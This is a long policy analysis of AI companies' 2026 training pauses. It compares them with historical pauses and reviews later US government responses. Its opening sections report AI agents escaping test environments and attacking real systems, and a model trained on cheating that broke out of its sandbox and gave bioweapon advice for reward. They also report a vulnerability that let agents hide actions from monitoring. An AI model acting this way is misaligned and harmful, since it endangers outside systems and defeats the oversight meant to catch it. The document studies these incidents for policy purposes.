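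ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic lifted its pause on outside testing before it had finished investigating. By 31 August, Anthropic suspected that the models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. It had not yet established whether the models knew they were attacking real systems. In a later assessment, Anthropic conceded that its pre-release audits had not warned it of such severe misalignment, and called the area "unsettled science".

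Anthropic tested one explanation by training a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it would give advice on making bioweapons if doing so would score well. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. This is fairly good evidence that rewarding cheating can lead to much wider misconduct, but it doesn't establish that this caused the July incidents. Anthropic says that cheating in training is not the only cause of such problems.

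OpenAI's September incident is harder to explain in this way. OpenAI said its training had already correctly penalised what the agent did. It dropped that model for good, which was a real sacrifice but also meant that OpenAI never had to show that the training could correct the behaviour. It then resumed work on its other frontier models with no internet access during training. OpenAI called this the responsible approach given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. In effect, OpenAI relied on containment because it didn't yet trust the models' behaviour enough. It plans to lift the restriction when its safeguards improve but did not say how much improvement would be enough, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier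 model training*.

There is a reasonable case for restarting at that point. Engineers can repair a test environment in weeks, but nobody knows how long it would take to explain why models behave as they do. Researchers also need to run models to study them. Anthropic, for example, was rerunning its models with small changes to the test to see what altered their behaviour. A rule against resuming any work until the company understands the cause could therefore stop the research that would find it.

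A company repairs only the gaps it finds. OpenAI spent much of August strengthening its environments, but an agent found another way out on 20 September. OpenAI then had agents attack the few services still connected to the internet, and the agents found weaknesses in almost every one. The pause was useful, but these weaknesses suggest that the August repairs had left a good deal undone.

Outsiders have not confirmed the later repairs either. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, found during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security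 overhaul* (2026). The pilot review was separate from the September pause and is the closest reported thing to an outside check on OpenAI's repairs.

### How costly the pauses were

When OpenAI announced its August pause, Gina Neff, who directs a technology research centre at the University of Cambridge, called it "the case for safety by press release" and asked whether voluntary safeguards could work without government oversight. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was very happy about the pause but said the details and follow-through mattered. tbreak quotes both.

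OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its frontier research, abandoned one model mid-training and shelved the release of another. Anthropic had 150 engineers on non-product work in the months before it went public. As far as the companies have said, no law required any of this. In February, Anthropic had dropped its unconditional pledge to pause, but it stopped some of its work several times afterwards.

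Some of the new safeguards may slow AI companies' work more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work being monitored. A company with a fixed amount of computing power could then do only 1/1.2, or about 83 per cent, as much of that work as before. Over a year, this is equivalent to stopping the work for two months, about four times the length of the August pause. The real loss is probably smaller, because OpenAI can buy more chips and doesn't monitor everything, but unlike a pause, it is ongoing.

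Anthropic's delay looks large or small depending on the comparison. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, a six-week delay would use up nearly half its lead. But if the delay set back all of Anthropic's progress by six weeks, and the length of task that AI can do doubles every four months, the longest tasks its best model could do at any given date would be only about 21 per cent shorter than without the delay.

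Investors did not seem to mind the six-week delay. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement. The rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, because the shares were recovering from a fall the week before and there was speculation about an announcement on encryption. Still, executives who fear that such a delay would frighten shareholders now have at least one counterexample.

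The pauses of 2026 show that a company may stop some of its work in response to a warning even when rivals continue and nobody is forcing it to, although skeptics often expect companies to do nothing. But the pauses lasted about as long as the repairs, and the companies restarted when they judged they had done enough. No company faced a problem that proved harder than expected and required a pause of months. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again. Repeated brief pauses could make a longer one easier to accept, but they could also make pausing seem like routine maintenance.

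Anthropic may face a harder test in January. Amodei has said the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security, but he has not said publicly how much progress would be enough.

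## How accidents led to pauses in other fields

The AI companies that paused work in 2026 mostly did so for days or weeks, and decided for themselves when to start again. In other fields, an accident or a warning has sometimes stopped work for years, often on a government's orders. Political scientists have tried to explain why some events have this effect while many others change very little.

### Why some disasters change policy

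The best-known explanation of when policy changes comes from John Kingdon's book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon argued that policy changes when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, and that the chance usually doesn't last long. Officials always face more problems than they have time for, and a disaster can make them notice one. But somebody still needs a workable proposal and the votes to pass it. Experts and campaigners sometimes work on proposals for years before anyone in power is interested, and the political climate shifts with elections, lobbying and the public mood.

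Kingdon described such disasters only loosely, so Thomas Birkland developed a definition that researchers could test. Birkland defines a potential *focusing event* as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or suggests that harm is coming, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, *During Disaster*, 2021). He calls it "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will get.

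Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Earthquakes and hurricanes can both wreck a city, but Birkland found that only earthquakes regularly led to new laws. *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards* (Birkland, 2005) lists the American laws beside the earthquakes that prompted them. California passed a law on safer school buildings after the Long Beach earthquake of 1933, and one on building near faults after the San Fernando earthquake of 1971. Congress created a national earthquake programme in 1977 but nothing similar for wind until 2004. Birkland could find only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, that had as much influence on state policy.

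He gives several reasons. A large community of seismologists and engineers wanted a national earthquake programme and kept pressing for it between disasters. Nobody can predict earthquakes, so people dread them more and have more reason to prepare buildings in advance. People in a hurricane's path can board up their houses and leave. California also had several large earthquakes, and people learned more from each one. Engineers could offer stronger buildings to protect people from earthquakes, whereas protection from hurricanes depended more on restricting where people could build, which was unpopular.

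Attention alone is often not enough to change policy. DeLeo and colleagues point out that school shootings in the United States get much attention but seldom lead to policy change, because opposing groups offer rival accounts of the problem. By contrast, the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to a major law on oil pollution the next year. Even a new law may do little more than send money to existing programmes. A response to one disaster can also do harm elsewhere. The profile page *Thomas A. Birkland* summarises a paper on Hurricane Katrina, which found that the turn to homeland security after September 11 had weakened the government's ability to manage natural disasters.

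### Five stops compared

The table lists five well-known cases. COVID-19 differs from the other four because governments stopped much of ordinary life rather than a risky technology, but it is probably the best recent test of whether a disaster makes people prepare for the next one.

| Case | Signal | Who could order a stop | Time from signal to stop | What stopped | Restart condition | What lasted |
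|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Scientists' worries about planned experiments, June 1973 | Nobody for the whole field, though funders could refuse money | 13 months | Two kinds of experiment | Better knowledge of the hazards, or good containment | Federal guidelines, which later became looser |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | Bird flu experiments in 2011, laboratory accidents in mid-2014 | The US government, for research it funded | About three years from the experiments, a few months from the accidents | Federal funding for some work on flu, SARS and MERS viruses | A new system for reviewing proposals | Extra review before funding |
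| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 | Each country's aviation regulator | Four and a half months from the October crash, three days from the March one (US) | Passenger flights by one type of aircraft | Changed software, new pilot training and the regulator's approval | Stricter US law on approving aircraft |
| German reactors, 2011 | The Fukushima accident in Japan | Federal and state governments | Four days | The seven oldest reactors still in use | A safety review, and then none | Closure of every reactor by April 2023 |
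| COVID-19, 2020 | Reports of unexplained pneumonia, December 2019 | National and local governments | About three weeks in Wuhan, up to three months in many other places | Schools, many workplaces, travel | Fewer infections, and later vaccination | Faster vaccine development and a partly finished international agreement |

### Biologists put off their own experiments

By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different species and grow the result in bacteria. They usually used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some worried about what would happen if an altered strain escaped the laboratory. After a discussion at a conference that June, participants asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger.

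In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One kind could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. The delay was to last until scientists understood the hazards better or had adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. Nobody had been hurt, and the group acknowledged that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

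The group had no power to enforce this. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, reports that even its keenest members didn't know how other scientists would react, because no new field had tried this before. Most reactions were supportive. Britain's Medical Research Council essentially banned the experiments, and one company that sold the necessary enzymes enclosed a notice that customers must not use them for the listed experiments.

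In February 1975, 153 people met at Asilomar in California to decide what should follow the moratorium. Some scientists were reluctant to call any experiment hazardous in case the moratorium became permanent. According to Berg, the debate changed when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and matching the precautions to it. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment, ranging from a ban on eating in the laboratory to airlocks and showers. It also recommended using bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. Most work could resume under these rules, but a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, were still considered too risky to do.

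The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, did not issue guidelines until June 1976. An early draft was so much looser than the Asilomar recommendations that 48 biologists signed a protest, and the committee tightened it. The NIH had no legal power to regulate anyone, though it had influence over its own staff and the people it funded. Congress considered several bills but passed none, partly because scientists lobbied to keep the matter with the NIH. Later the Food and Drug Administration extended the rules to many companies by refusing to approve products made without following them.

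Reviews in 1977 and 1978 concluded that the worst fears would not come true, and the NIH relaxed its rules. The moratorium may therefore have been a false alarm. It did fairly little harm, though not everybody thought such precautions were worthwhile. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who complained at a 1973 meeting that safety measures would reduce the number of grants and slow cancer research, and argued that "it behooves us to accept some risk".

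### The gain-of-function pause

Some virologists give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to learn how it might acquire them in nature. News emerged in 2011 that two teams had made H5N1 bird flu able to spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, flu researchers agreed to pause such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

The US government paused funding for some gain-of-function research only in October 2014, after embarrassing laboratory accidents that summer. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the National Institutes of Health campus. Neither accident involved gain-of-function research. But critics had been asking for limits on that research for nearly three years, so they had a proposal ready when officials suddenly became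 interested in laboratory safety, much as John Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict.

The pause stopped about twenty projects, and the NIH later let roughly half of them go ahead as exceptions. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced an extra review for the riskiest proposals. The government had not shown that the research was safe, and the argument continued. In May 2025, President Trump ordered another stop to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

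### One crash and then another

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused the aircraft's software to push the nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had the power to ground the 737 MAX, but instead it reminded pilots how to respond to the problem and let airlines keep flying the aircraft while Boeing worked on the software. That December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

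Another Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019 and killed 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, European regulators the day after that, and the United States on 13 March. The American grounding lasted 20 months.

The Ethiopian crash made bad luck a far less plausible explanation. Suppose, for illustration, that a normal airliner has one fatal crash in every five million flights and that a new type has made 500,000 flights. The expected number of crashes is 0.1, so the chance of at least one is

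1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5 per cent,

while the chance of at least two is

1 − e^(−0.1) × (1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.5 per cent.

A regulator could dismiss a coincidence with a 1-in-10 chance, but hardly one with a chance of about 1 in 200. This calculation makes the FAA look better than it should, however, because the agency already knew about the software. Its analysts had understood the October crash well enough to forecast more crashes, and the agency had accepted the risk that another would happen before the repair.

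It also mattered that several regulators could act separately. China could close its airspace to the aircraft without first persuading the FAA, and each country that followed made it harder for the others to explain why they hadn't done the same.

### Fukushima seen from Germany and from France

The Fukushima accident in March 2011 gave every country with nuclear power the same warning at the same time. Four days after the earthquake and tsunami that caused it, Germany's government announced that the country's seven oldest working reactors would shut down for three months. By August, a new law had made those closures permanent and set closing dates for the remaining reactors.

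Investigators had found no new fault in German reactors, and a tsunami like Japan's was not a realistic threat to them. But Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement and had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before the Fukushima accident, and an important state election was two weeks away. Officials therefore had a plan to return to and strong political reasons to do so.

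France, Britain and the United States checked their reactors, ordered improvements such as better emergency equipment, and kept them running. France got about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power and Germany less than a quarter, so the same decision would have cost France much more. Germany acted hastily, and a court later ruled that the order to close one plant, Biblis, had been unlawful. In 2021 the government agreed to pay energy companies about €2.4 billion in compensation for the phase-out. Coal and gas replaced part of the lost output, so the closures created health risks of their own.

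### What a pandemic did not change

COVID-19 attracted far more attention than any other event here. DeLeo and colleagues tracked mentions of several infectious diseases in the *New York Times* and the US Congressional Record from 1995 to 2020, and concluded that the pandemic had a profound effect on both. But by March 2021, when more than two million people had died, they saw little sign of lessons that would help with similar threats.

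They argue that the COVID-19 pandemic was not a classic focusing event. Experts had expected something like it, it built up over weeks, and it affected the whole world rather than one place. It also went on for years, so officials were still dealing with the emergency when public attention was at its height. By the time they could have prepared for the next pandemic, many people wanted to forget this one. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, and they still had to negotiate a central part, on sharing dangerous germs and the benefits of studying them.

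Millions of deaths did not lead to good pandemic policy, although vaccine makers did learn to work much faster. Anyone who expects a large enough AI disaster to lead to good policy has to explain why those deaths did not.

### The warnings nobody remembers

People remember these cases because someone halted the work or because the event was enormous, so they are a misleading guide to how often warnings work. Suppose that 5 per cent of serious warnings lead to a stop, and that people remember 80 per cent of those warnings but only 5 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 warnings, they would remember 40 that led to a stop and about 48 that did not. Nearly half of the warnings they remembered would have led to a stop, compared with 5 per cent of all warnings.

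Few researchers have counted events that led to no change, but *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) came close. It covered 85 countries that had rated their own progress on 22 measures for reducing disaster risk, on a scale from 1 to 5, and compared their average ratings for 2007–2011 with those for 2011–2015. Countries did not improve more if their disasters in the earlier period were worse or more frequent than usual for them. The relationship was very weak and slightly negative, whether the researchers counted deaths, people affected, money lost or the number of disasters.

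Sixty-three of the 85 countries reported improvement anyway. Someone who looked only at countries that had suffered badly would probably have found better policies afterwards in most of them, and might have credited the disasters. Individual countries differed widely. Disasters hit both Chile and Japan unusually hard in those years, but Chile reported one of the biggest improvements in the study and Japan reported almost none.

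The study has limits as evidence about pauses. Governments rated their own progress and may have overrated it, and four years is a short time for a policy to change. "Severe" also meant severe by a country's own standards. Australia scored nearly three times its usual level of deaths with a total of 21, a much smaller event than people usually mean by an AI disaster. The researchers were also looking for gradual improvement, rather than for anyone stopping a dangerous activity. No comparable count of warnings and stops seems to exist for new technologies, so the share of warnings that lead to a pause is unknown, but it is probably much lower than the famous cases suggest.

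### What a stop needs and what frontier AI has

The famous cases are still useful when compared with cases where no pause followed. The FAA had the same legal power after the Indonesian crash as after the Ethiopian one, but it grounded the plane only after the second. French officials could have closed reactors just as German officials did. An authority that can order a stop may be close to necessary for a large pause, but it isn't sufficient.

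In frontier AI, this authority exists mainly inside the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic can stop their own training quickly, as they showed in 2026. But in November Amodei was still asking for the US government to have the power to halt a dangerous model. The European Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model in the European market, but the company can still train or use it elsewhere. The NIH's experience shows that officials without a regulator's powers can do a good deal if the people doing the work depend on their funding, but AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers.

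The earlier pauses also applied to things that were easy to identify. A regulator can tell a 737 MAX from other aircraft, and Berg's group described its two kinds of experiment precisely enough for any biologist to recognise them. For AI, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting the computing power that a developer may use to train a model. Large training runs need many specialised chips, which officials could in principle count and track, rather as the enzyme supplier could put conditions on its customers in 1974. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If training methods became twice as efficient every year, after three years a fixed limit would allow models that had once needed eight times as much. The paper therefore recommends that experts revise the limit regularly.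 Even a regularly revised limit would not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI had already trained the models involved.

The amount of disruption a pause would cause helps explain how far people were willing to go. Airlines had other aircraft, the gain-of-function pause affected about twenty projects, and Germany could do without its oldest reactors more easily than France could have done without the reactors that supplied most of its electricity. AI companies have tolerated pauses of a few weeks. Stopping all frontier training would be more like grounding every new airliner at once, and nobody has tested whether governments or investors would accept it.

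Knowing the cause of a problem seems to matter less for stopping work than for restarting it. Berg's group stopped without an accident, and Germany closed its reactors because of an accident that could hardly have happened there. But the 737 MAX returned to service because engineers knew what had gone wrong and could show they had fixed it. Without that knowledge, a pause may end when a committee finishes its work, as with gain-of-function research, or it may never end, as in Germany. This is a problem for AI, because companies in 2026 often restarted without being able to explain why their models had misbehaved. Al Ramiah and colleagues also point out that aviation regulators can use long records of accidents and known kinds of failure, which do not exist for advanced AI. The crash calculation can't be done for break-ins by AI agents, because nobody knows how many would be normal.

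In Kingdon's terms, the proposals are the part that people can prepare before any disaster. Al Ramiah and colleagues say they do not assume the political will for a pause exists, and aim to describe what a pause would require. Preparing this early makes sense if the chance to act would be brief, although Germany's example suggests that a proposal prepared in advance may not fit the event that revives it.

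The biologists of 1974 are the most encouraging comparison, because they stopped before anybody was hurt. But the leading researchers were a fairly small group, many relied on the same funders, and they had almost nothing to sell yet. They postponed some interesting experiments in response to Berg's letter, whereas anyone writing a similar letter today would be asking rival AI companies to postpone their main products.

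## How governments and the public respond to AI incidents

The biologists who paused some of their experiments in 1974 could do so because they ran the experiments themselves. Stopping rival AI companies would probably take a government, and governments are more likely to act if an incident has frightened the public or their own officials. In August 2026, researchers who share the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's call for a halt tried to work out which incidents might have that effect, but they were not optimistic.

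### Eight criteria for an effective warning

The researchers proposed eight criteria that an event would have to meet to bring about effective action.

1. **Likely.** The event is plausible, given what people know now.
2. **Timely.** It comes while there is still time to prevent something worse.
3. **Visceral.** People notice it and it makes a strong impression on them.
4. **Sudden.** It happens quickly enough for people to experience it as a single moment. If it builds up slowly, they get used to it.
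5. **Unexpected.** The people who need persuading had not already predicted it.
6. **Attributed to AI.** People believe that AI caused it, whether or not that is true.
7. **Backlash.** It makes people hostile to further AI development rather than enthusiastic about it.
8. **Response available.** Well-placed advocates already have a workable policy to offer, and people have seen easier policies fail.

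The researchers graded possible events on only the first seven criteria, because the eighth depends mostly on what people have prepared. The eighth criterion is close to what Kingdon meant by a ready proposal.

An event can be both likely and unexpected only if experts foresee it and the public doesn't. This is awkward for campaigners, because each public warning about a danger makes it a little less surprising when it happens.

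### A pandemic, a war and a blackout

A pandemic started with AI's help would be visceral, sudden and unexpected. The researchers also think it plausible, but doubt that people could trace it to AI. Scientists still disagree about the origins of COVID-19 and the 1918 flu. Investigators would also have to show that whoever made the germ had depended on AI, and the germ itself might carry no trace of that. An AI company's records could help if the company had kept the right conversations, connected them with the outbreak and told the authorities. But a competent attacker could spread the work over several accounts or use a downloaded model that no company monitors.

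The researchers may be too pessimistic here. By their own definition, people only have to believe that AI was responsible, and many might believe it on weak evidence. But a severe pandemic could leave governments with little attention for anything else while AI development continued at much the same speed.

Military uses meet the criteria less well. About 80,000 American personnel use the Maven Smart System, which helps commanders make sense of sensor data and choose targets. Much of this work is secret, it has grown over several years, and the people who see it mostly see an advantage. Film of an armed robot confronting a person would be visceral, but there was no great public reaction when Ukraine captured a position in April 2026 using only unmanned machines. If police used such robots against a crowd, people might blame the police or the manufacturer rather than the companies training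 frontier models. If better software let one drone beat ten, generals might be impressed, but they would probably ask for more of it.

A cyberattack on infrastructure makes an impression when it disrupts daily life. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, a fuel supplier in the south-eastern United States. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down and drivers queued for petrol. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, but few people outside the security field remember it.

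Investigators could probably tie an infrastructure attack to AI more easily than a pandemic. However, people have expected such attacks for years, and a gradual increase in them might never alarm everyone at once. If a hostile state were behind the attack, the public would probably be angry at that state.

The researchers concluded that, quite plausibly, no warning shot will lead to an appropriate response, so people should act now. They wanted a halt before they did this analysis, and their grades are judgements that nobody has checked against past events. They also accept that several warnings and imperfect laws might together produce effective control.

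### How an incident can speed AI up

The backlash criterion is hard to meet in nearly all of these cases, because people may respond to a danger from AI by wanting more AI. Suppose attackers use a model to find flaws in a hospital's software faster than its staff can fix them. The hospital then needs a model that finds flaws at least as quickly, and developers can argue that they should release the next model soon, before attackers have something as good. Anthropic made a related argument in 2025, after attackers used Claude to carry out most of a hacking operation.

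Rivalry between countries has a similar effect. If AI gives one country's army an advantage, other governments will probably want to catch up, and that country's own government will see little reason to give the advantage up.

The argument from defence has some merit, as Hugging Face's investigation showed, but it mainly supports giving defenders access to existing models. A pause in training new models would leave defenders with the tools they have. However, attackers might keep improving with downloadable models or models from countries that hadn't paused, so the defenders' lead could shrink.

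People who hope for a warning shot therefore have to allow for the chance that it makes things worse. If an incident has probability b of slowing AI development by S months and otherwise speeds it up by A months, its expected effect is a delay of

b × S − (1 − b) × A.

If an incident could either slow AI development by six months or speed it up by two, the probability of a slowdown has to be above 25 per cent for the incident to cause any delay on average. These numbers are illustrative, but even an incident that frightens everybody could leave development going faster than before.

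### The criteria applied to Hugging Face

The researchers did not grade the Hugging Face break-in, so the judgements in this table are not theirs.

| Criterion | How the break-in measures up |
|---|---|
| Likely | Met, since it happened |
| Timely | Probably met, if a response takes months rather than years |
| Visceral | Mostly not met, as it injured nobody and interrupted no public service |
| Sudden | Partly met, since OpenAI disclosed it in one day but the most alarming details came five weeks later |
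| Unexpected | Met for most of the public, less so for people who already expected it |
| Attributed to AI | Met, because OpenAI said its own models did it |
| Backlash | Mixed, with calls for restraint and calls for better AI defences |
| Response available | Partly met, with proposals for testing and reporting but little official support for a pause |

As a warning sign, the break-in was strongest on attribution, where a pandemic would be weakest, but few people outside the industry had reason to feel affected by it. A smaller failure that left petrol stations without fuel might have made a stronger impression than 700 agents attacking a company most people had never heard of.

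Many of the people who did take it seriously asked for oversight. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called for compulsory independent testing, disclosure of security incidents and international cooperation, according to WTOP. In September, Carson (2026) made more detailed proposals in *The people building the most powerful AI*. Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, wants companies to report serious incidents in internal training and testing and to keep the logs. He also wants guaranteed access for independent auditors and binding standards for risky internal tests.

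These measures fit what went wrong in July, and none of them would stop anyone from training a model. If the break-in had met all eight criteria, Congress might still have responded with an inspection regime, because that was the policy prominent people were advocating.

### What Washington had done before July

Some of the most important government actions came before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July, so they could not have been responses to the disclosure.

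| Date in 2026 | Act | Binding? | Before or after 21 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order on vetting frontier models | Not for developers | Before |
| 12–30 June | Export controls on two Anthropic models | Yes | Before |
| June | White House request that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6 | No | Before |
| 29 September | White House accord with six technology executives | No | After |
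| November | New House caucus on AI safety | No | After |
| 16 November | Commerce Department rule on Chinese developers' access to restricted chips | Yes | After, but about exports |

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directed the National Security Agency to use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

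The White House had planned to sign an order in May but postponed the ceremony. President Trump worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The review period was originally going to be 90 days, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

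Such a review would probably have missed the July break-in, because most of the agents ran on a prototype not meant for release and the agencies had until 1 August to design the scheme. Concern about AI can also increase its use. The order directed agencies to expand AI-based defences and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

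### The government switches off two models

Ten days after the executive order, on 12 June, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The ban included foreign nationals living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to make sure it complied. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

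Mythos was Anthropic's most capable model, and Fable was a version with extra safeguards for the public. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had found a method that the government considered a way around those safeguards. Anthropic said that the method exposed only a few minor software flaws, that other companies' models could find them too, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new frontier model releases.

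Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but outsiders couldn't judge the government's case either. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the government published neither the order nor its legal basis. The most likely basis is a 2018 law under which the Commerce Department can tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence. The department had often used such letters to control sales of chips to China, but never so broadly. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

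The government partly relaxed the order on 26 June, when it let selected American organisations use Mythos, and lifted the rest on 30 June. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* quotes a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity. These promises about conduct don't show that the reported method no longer worked.

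The order restricting who could use two finished models was the closest thing to a state-ordered pause of a frontier model in 2026. It shows that the federal government can cut off access within hours, without a new law. The order didn't forbid Anthropic to train new models, though the loss of access for its foreign staff may have slowed its work.

The government acted quickly but without clear rules. Nobody outside the negotiations knew what it had found unacceptable or what would end the suspension. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites legal scholars who call this approach "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law. Some people also suspected that the government had singled Anthropic out, because the Department of War had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February.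 A president who can stop a model quickly can also do so for bad reasons, or decline to stop one made by a company he likes.

The request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 restricted only customers, so it did not cover OpenAI's own tests, where the agents that used GPT-5.6 Sol in the July break-in were running. In June the government suspended two models over a method that Anthropic called minor, but after the much more serious events of July, OpenAI itself decided which work to stop.

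### The response after July

Congress became visibly alarmed in September, seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, but the disclosure was not the immediate cause. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, traced the alarm to warnings from Anthropic insiders that week, when Coxon and Benton resigned. One House Democrat wanted Congress to "act with urgency".

The break-in may still have contributed. Carson notes that Amodei cited it as one reason for slowing down in his first essay on the subject, published on 12 September. An incident can persuade insiders first, and their reaction can then persuade politicians. But so many things happened that month that it's hard to say what Congress would have done without the break-in.

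Congress did little at first. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards (CBS News, 2026, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). But *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) found no consensus, with Trump still opposed to regulation. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) called agreement on federal rules "almost unimaginable this year". By 16 September the window to act before the midterm elections was "essentially shut" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*).

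So alarm and proposals arrived together, but the political conditions were poor. An election was close, and the president could veto whatever passed.

The White House accord followed on 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists the signatories as Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The accord left room for future regulation but relied mostly on voluntary steps, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Trump described the approach as self-policing, and the accord gave the government no new power to stop anyone from developing AI. It may have been a response to the events of July, the resignations or Amodei's essay.

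### The midterms and the bills that followed

On 3 November, Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they won at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new Congress meets in January. The Business Times reports that the result and public concern have made safety legislation more likely.

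The Democrats' majorities are large, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, four more than the Democrats have. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 House Republicans. That is possible, since some Republicans have joined Democrats in proposing to slow AI development, but supporters would have to write the bill with those Republicans in mind.

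Lawmakers haven't agreed on what the bill should say. According to AP, the leading ideas include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and mandatory incident reports. Some lawmakers want companies to keep a "kill switch" for stopping their own systems. Sanders has gone further and proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence.

Lau and colleagues describe a new version of a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would expand incident reporting. The bill would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Its sponsor, Lori Trahan, may proceed without her Republican co-author, who has not yet supported the changes. Lawmakers also disagree about whether a federal law should override state laws. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would reduce their authority.

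Some proposals would give governments the power to halt a model. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants officials to be able to stop the release of catastrophically risky models. The new bipartisan House caucus plans to quickly investigate the causes of AI failures and advise Congress on how to respond. That would be useful after another incident like the one involving Hugging Face, although the caucus can't order a company to stop.

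Congress seemed to agree more easily on restricting chip sales to China. In November, a scandal over Nvidia's links to China increased support for several existing export bills, and leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Under the eight criteria, the response was already available, and the backlash was against a foreign rival. But these measures would slow China's developers without restricting American ones.

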